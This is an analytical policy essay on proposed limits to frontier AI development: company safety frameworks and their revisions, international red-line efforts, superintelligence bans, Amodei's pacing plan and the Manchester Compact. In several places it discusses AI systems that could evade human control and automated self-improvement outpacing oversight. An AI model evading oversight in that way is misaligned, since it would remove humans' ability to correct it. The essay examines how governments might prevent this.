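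Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies often qualified their most important promises, including promises to pause, with phrases such as "may consider". Much of this vagueness was avoidable, since a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

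These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful company could score poorly and a careless one could score well. The benchmark also comes largely from SaferAI's own earlier work, and companies might reasonably reply that no one yet knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe as engineers do for a reactor. But the low scores are a serious problem for a law like California's, which depends on outsiders being able to tell when a company has broken its commitments.

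### Three commitments that changed

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. The company responded with principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge on weapons was simple enough for anyone to understand, and journalists could check contracts against it.

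Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead its development. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

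People can reasonably disagree about whether Google should work on weapons, and a company in a democracy has a respectable argument for helping to defend that democracy. But Google replaced its prohibition with a standard after less than seven years, without asking anyone outside the company. The pledge was clear, but it failed because the company came to want the work it ruled out.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

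The reasoning is that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, withholding it does little for public safety and drives customers away from the careful company. This is sometimes true. If anyone can already get the same hacking help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal protects few people. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if several companies measure risk relative to one another. If one developer drops a safeguard and a second relaxes its own to stay just above it, a third can then cite both. OpenAI's conditions would slow such a decline, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

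Conditional promises can be effective. In Barrett's threshold game, players who knew the danger threshold held back as long as they expected the others to. A promise to stay careful as long as rivals do could work the same way if every developer made it and could verify the others' behaviour. OpenAI's clause is not part of such an agreement, so one careless competitor is enough to release the company from its ordinary requirements.

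Anthropic gave up the strongest commitment of the three. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, the company promised to pause training if models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise to pause and instead offered public safety goals and regular risk reports. It also said it would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

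Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. The company had also found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and thought that no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but thought it a bad sign for society's readiness. He worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people.

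Anthropic's argument about rivals is hard to dismiss, since the threshold game also predicts that restraint will collapse when each player doubts the others. But the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its original promise was valuable largely because it did not depend on what they did. Within nine months, METR's findings suggested that the company might have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and by then it no longer had an unconditional promise to stop.

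### When the company can change the rule

In all three cases, the company bound by the limit could also rewrite it, and did so when it became harder to keep. Public criticism followed each change but reversed none of them. California now requires companies to publish a justification when they change their frameworks, which makes quiet revisions harder but gives nobody the right to block them.

Three well-known retreats are a biased sample, because companies rarely make news by keeping their commitments. But Anthropic also kept a limit under heavy pressure. In the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, it refused the Pentagon's demand to remove its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic risked losing a customer in that dispute, whereas it could have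 lost its place at the frontier by pausing training.

A statute would change the incentives because it would bind all competing companies at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both justified their changes by pointing to rivals who might not hold back. An American law that applied to every American developer would remove much of that excuse, though not the part that concerns China. The collapse of the companies' promises is therefore a poor guide to how a statutory limit would fare.

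Legislators loosen AI laws too. New York removed its release ban before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties shortly before they were due. But they made those changes in public and needed votes to do so. The record contains no case of a statute stopping a frontier developer from doing research it wanted to continue. Social scoring was never an important business for these companies, and they can make image generators that refuse to undress people. The Commission's decision on Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first serious test of AI law against frontier developers, but even that case would be about how well they assessed the risks of their research.

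## Proposals and negotiations for limits on frontier AI development

Since 2024, companies, campaigners and governments have proposed limits that could stop frontier research, which no law has yet done.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | How a breach would come to light | How the limit could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Models whose risks a company cannot keep below its own thresholds | Each company | The company's own reports | The company changes its thresholds |
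| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Left for governments to choose | Governments, by agreement | Left to the agreement | Left to the agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | All development of superintelligence | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Some uses of AI, and development of the most powerful systems | Parliament | Tests by a new regulator | A change in the law |
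| Dario Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Using a much more capable model to build its successors; training that outruns safety | A government agency | Evaluators inside each company | The wait expires after 60 to 90 days unless extended; training resumes once safety improves |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | AI outside human control | G20 governments | Checks by independent experts | Nothing specified |

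### Thresholds in Seoul, red lines in New York

Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Zhipu, made the earliest of these promises at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below its threshold. Rivals in different countries could agree to such strong wording because each company set its own thresholds. Twenty-one months later, Anthropic, one of the sixteen, dropped its promise to pause training.

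At the AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit produced no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The call left the choice of red lines to governments, which made it easier for people with different fears to sign.

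The Future Society, a nonprofit that helped launch the Global Call, tried to work out some details that December. It invited 76 experts from 16 countries to a private session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London that year. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, biological and chemical weapons were the most promising subject, because treaties already ban them. Several participants wanted courts to apply those treaties to AI, which would avoid the need to negotiate new and possibly weaker ones.

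Setting a limit on self-improvement was much harder. One suggestion was to forbid running AI systems from updating their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Like the early rules on recombinant DNA, this would restrict a technique, so developers would know when they were using it. But it would not affect the way companies automate research now, with one model helping people to train the next. Participants noted that this kind of automation had already begun and that any threshold for it would look arbitrary.

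The Future Society's participants broadly agreed that small steps were more practical than waiting for a treaty. For example, governments could write safeguards into their purchasing contracts or adapt a model law. The Future Society was campaigning for an international agreement and had no reason to exaggerate doubts about a treaty, which makes those doubts more persuasive. However, it chose the participants and published no count of their views.

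By 5 December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, as The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. His request is looser than the Global Call's because it is for managing risks rather than prohibiting something, and its deadline is almost eleven months later. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to pursue it.

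### What governments wanted from the UN

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The dialogue is a forum for discussion and covers only civilian AI, so it was not expected to adopt a limit.

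The more than 1,500 written submissions help to explain why a global limit is difficult. Governments were the only group to put "capacity-building" first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The ranking is only a rough guide because the consultation was open, but it suggests that many of the governments whose consent a global limit would need worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

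An agreement could combine limits on frontier AI with help for poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the November summit in Barbados urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted certain chemicals and had a fund to help developing countries replace them. Chips are more awkward as compensation because a country could use them for the research that the agreement limited.

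Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, told reporters in Geneva that countries need not wait for all 193 members to agree before protecting children from AI. Rein Tammsaar, one of the dialogue's chairs, called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not "stop the innovation". The next dialogue will take place in New York in 2027.

### A ban with nobody to lift it

The best-known proposal for a ban is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and more than 100,000 people have since signed. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would remain in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

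The ban would stay in place unless both conditions were met, and meeting them would allow governments to lift it but not oblige them to. Doubtful scientists could block superintelligence even if 90% of the public wanted it because they expected it to cure cancer, and an unwilling public could block it even if scientists were confident.

A consensus test needs a defined group of scientists and a required level of agreement. Suppose 95% of researchers at AI companies thought superintelligence would be safe, but only 40% of academics did. A survey with four company researchers for every academic would find 84% agreement, while one with the reverse ratio would find 51%. Supporters and opponents of lifting the ban could each cite a properly conducted survey.

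"Will be done" is also a stricter condition than "can be done". Even if someone proved that a safe method exists, a careless company might ignore it. Scientists would therefore have to predict how developers and regulators would behave, and computer scientists are not especially good at that.

Getting evidence is a bigger difficulty, because the most direct way to find out whether people can control a superintelligence is to build one, which the ban forbids. Researchers would have to argue from weaker systems, and this might never satisfy anyone who doubted that such systems were a good guide. Supporters of the ban can reply that the burden of proof belongs on those who want to build a superintelligence when a mistake could be irreversible. That is reasonable, but it means that a ban presented as temporary could easily become permanent.

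"Public buy-in" is at least as hard to establish. The statement does not specify whether a poll would be enough or which country's public must agree, though everyone would face the danger.

The statement does not specify who would apply either test. The UN's scientific panel could assess the state of scientific opinion, and its first report, in July 2026, discussed superintelligence, but the panel only advises governments. In practice, a legislature that passed the ban would probably decide when its conditions had been met, and a later legislature eager for economic growth could declare them met. A statute could reduce this danger by specifying the panel, the majority it needed and the vote that had to follow.

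A short public statement can't do all that, and its vagueness helped it attract signatures from people who would disagree about whether to ever lift the ban.

### Bans in draft

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in the US Congress that included neither test. Their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Congress would therefore control when the pause ended.

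The bill's definition may be hard to apply, however. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as those able to dominate humans, according to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Models already exceed most people at programming and mathematics, so a court would have to decide how many human abilities a system must match or exceed to be covered.

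The term "superintelligence" could also become confusing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered officials to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If the new term catches on, Americans could reasonably take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on all AI.

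In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members from both Houses of Parliament, has asked for a broader law. Its September 2026 press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says that some uses of AI "should be prohibited outright because they are incompatible with human rights". A public consultation would settle the details.

In its full report, the committee also calls for a ban on developing very powerful AI that may be able to evade human control, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The press release did not mention this ban, although it would affect frontier companies much more than the others. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has his own bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by ControlAI, but bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent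 Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The committee has thought more about enforcement than most advocates of a ban. A new regulator could test systems, refuse approval and order companies to withdraw a product. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, which now relies on their cooperation. The committee also warned that the "mere presence" of a human in an automated decision is not meaningful involvement. It was discussing decisions about individuals, but the same problem would arise under any rule requiring human supervision of AI research.

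Britain's privacy regulator told the committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to data protection insurmountable under present law. In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) doubt that one regulator could know enough about every industry. That objection is stronger for AI in hospitals and law firms than for frontier development, which is a single specialised activity. The government's reply was due by 14 November. In December, Business Quarter reported that Burnham had since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

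### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei published his plan for American legislation and OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits, based partly on perplexity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He wants companies to develop AI more slowly instead.

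Under the plan, frontier companies would have to assess a model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Regulators could block any training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

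Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. For example, suppose the next model takes six months to build and each model halves the time needed for its successor. The following model would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and in theory an endless series would fit into a single year. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping with its successor, no chain of models could have more than about four such steps in a year, however fast the research became. With a 60-day wait, the maximum would be about six.

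The wait limits the number of steps but not their size. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". METR's latest figures support his concern. Time horizons are doubling about every 110 days, so even a 90-day wait is shorter than one doubling. A developer that kept updating a single model might also claim it had never finished a new one. Somebody would also have to decide when a model was "much more capable" than the last.

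Amodei wants an agency to block the training of models that exceed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but those thresholds do not yet exist and he gives no values for them. He suggests that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, could set them. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's (Associated Press, 2026), which is very little for an agency that would have to overrule some of the world's richest companies.

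The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the required risk assessments but doubts that a regulator could stop companies from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

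### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and ensure that humans always retain control of AI. The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had briefed him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated the day before. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

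This is a strong reason to look for a limit but gives little help in deciding where to set it, because the published quotations do not identify a level of capability at which oversight would fail. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players who did not know where the danger began proposed ambitious targets and then did much less than they had promised.

10 Downing Street lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Negotiators could fairly easily turn openness and outside checks into precise duties, for example by setting a deadline for reporting incidents. Human control is the actual limit, and it is much harder to define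 because supervision can easily become a formality.

Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign in November 2027, but has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. If METR's doubling time holds, time horizons will have grown about tenfold by then. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, so governments could start the technical work sooner. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and each country would still have to pass its own rules.

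### Objections from Washington and the industry

In September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and has made winning the AI race against China a national priority.

The Trump administration accepts some checks. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". The accord sets no common method of testing, and the government does not appoint the evaluators. An evaluator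 could report that a model was dangerous, but the company would decide what to do about it.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry turns its regulator to its own advantage, Axios reported in December. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar argument. He said that rules for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write those rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complained that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could switch it off.

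In response to the first complaint, Amodei says smaller companies would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, takes a similar approach. According to amuseonx's newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill reserves its most demanding assessments for developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. No start-up would come close to these thresholds. But the newsletter warns that if only a few firms were licensed to carry out assessments, a growing company could run out of money while waiting to be assessed.

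Some people who want stricter limits also worry about regulatory capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot reliably judge how dangerous a model may become, so companies could carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, looked at Anthropic's lobbying and said the company had supported only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

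Bullock's evidence is more telling than the general suspicion because it concerns what Anthropic did. The plan itself is stronger than that bill and would let states set stricter rules, so the evidence does not count against it. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his main priorities, and Bullock has suggested that Congress draft the bill and see whether Anthropic supports it.

Any binding law would need votes from both parties. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. They would need 11, and up to 40 House Republicans, to override a veto from Trump. Wiblin thinks a strong bill is unlikely to get that much support, but expects wider support for protecting models from theft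 and requiring companies to report incidents.

### Useful work and the lead over China

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, slowing AI development could lead to more deaths. Several of the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also worried that an early limit would block useful work. This objection is strongest against a general pause. Under a 60-to-90-day wait, medical researchers could use a new model as soon as it passed its safety tests, although they might get the next one later than they otherwise would.

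The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the government to prepare for limits on frontier AI development but not impose them yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that the institute's researchers are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the risk of badly designed regulation. They want the government first to learn more about automated AI research and develop ways of verifying agreements. If research later passed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. This approach would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. But someone still has to write the thresholds, and the government might be no readier to act when research passes them.

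Fear of losing to China is probably the most influential objection in Washington. Amodei himself estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by one month, which is only a guess, four waits in a year would shorten that lead by four months. The real loss could be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to tighten chip export controls and restrict China's remote access to data centres.

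China's stated position is closer to Burnham's than talk of a race suggests. In October 2023 China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, under which developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But the initiative has no measurable boundary either, and it opposes using technological barriers to hold back other countries' AI. The export controls that might persuade American politicians to accept a slowdown are therefore likely to make an agreement with China harder.

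The Athens participants thought any universal limit on self-improvement would first require coordination between the United States and China. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would help each government learn about the other's accidents, but it would not commit either to stop any AI development.
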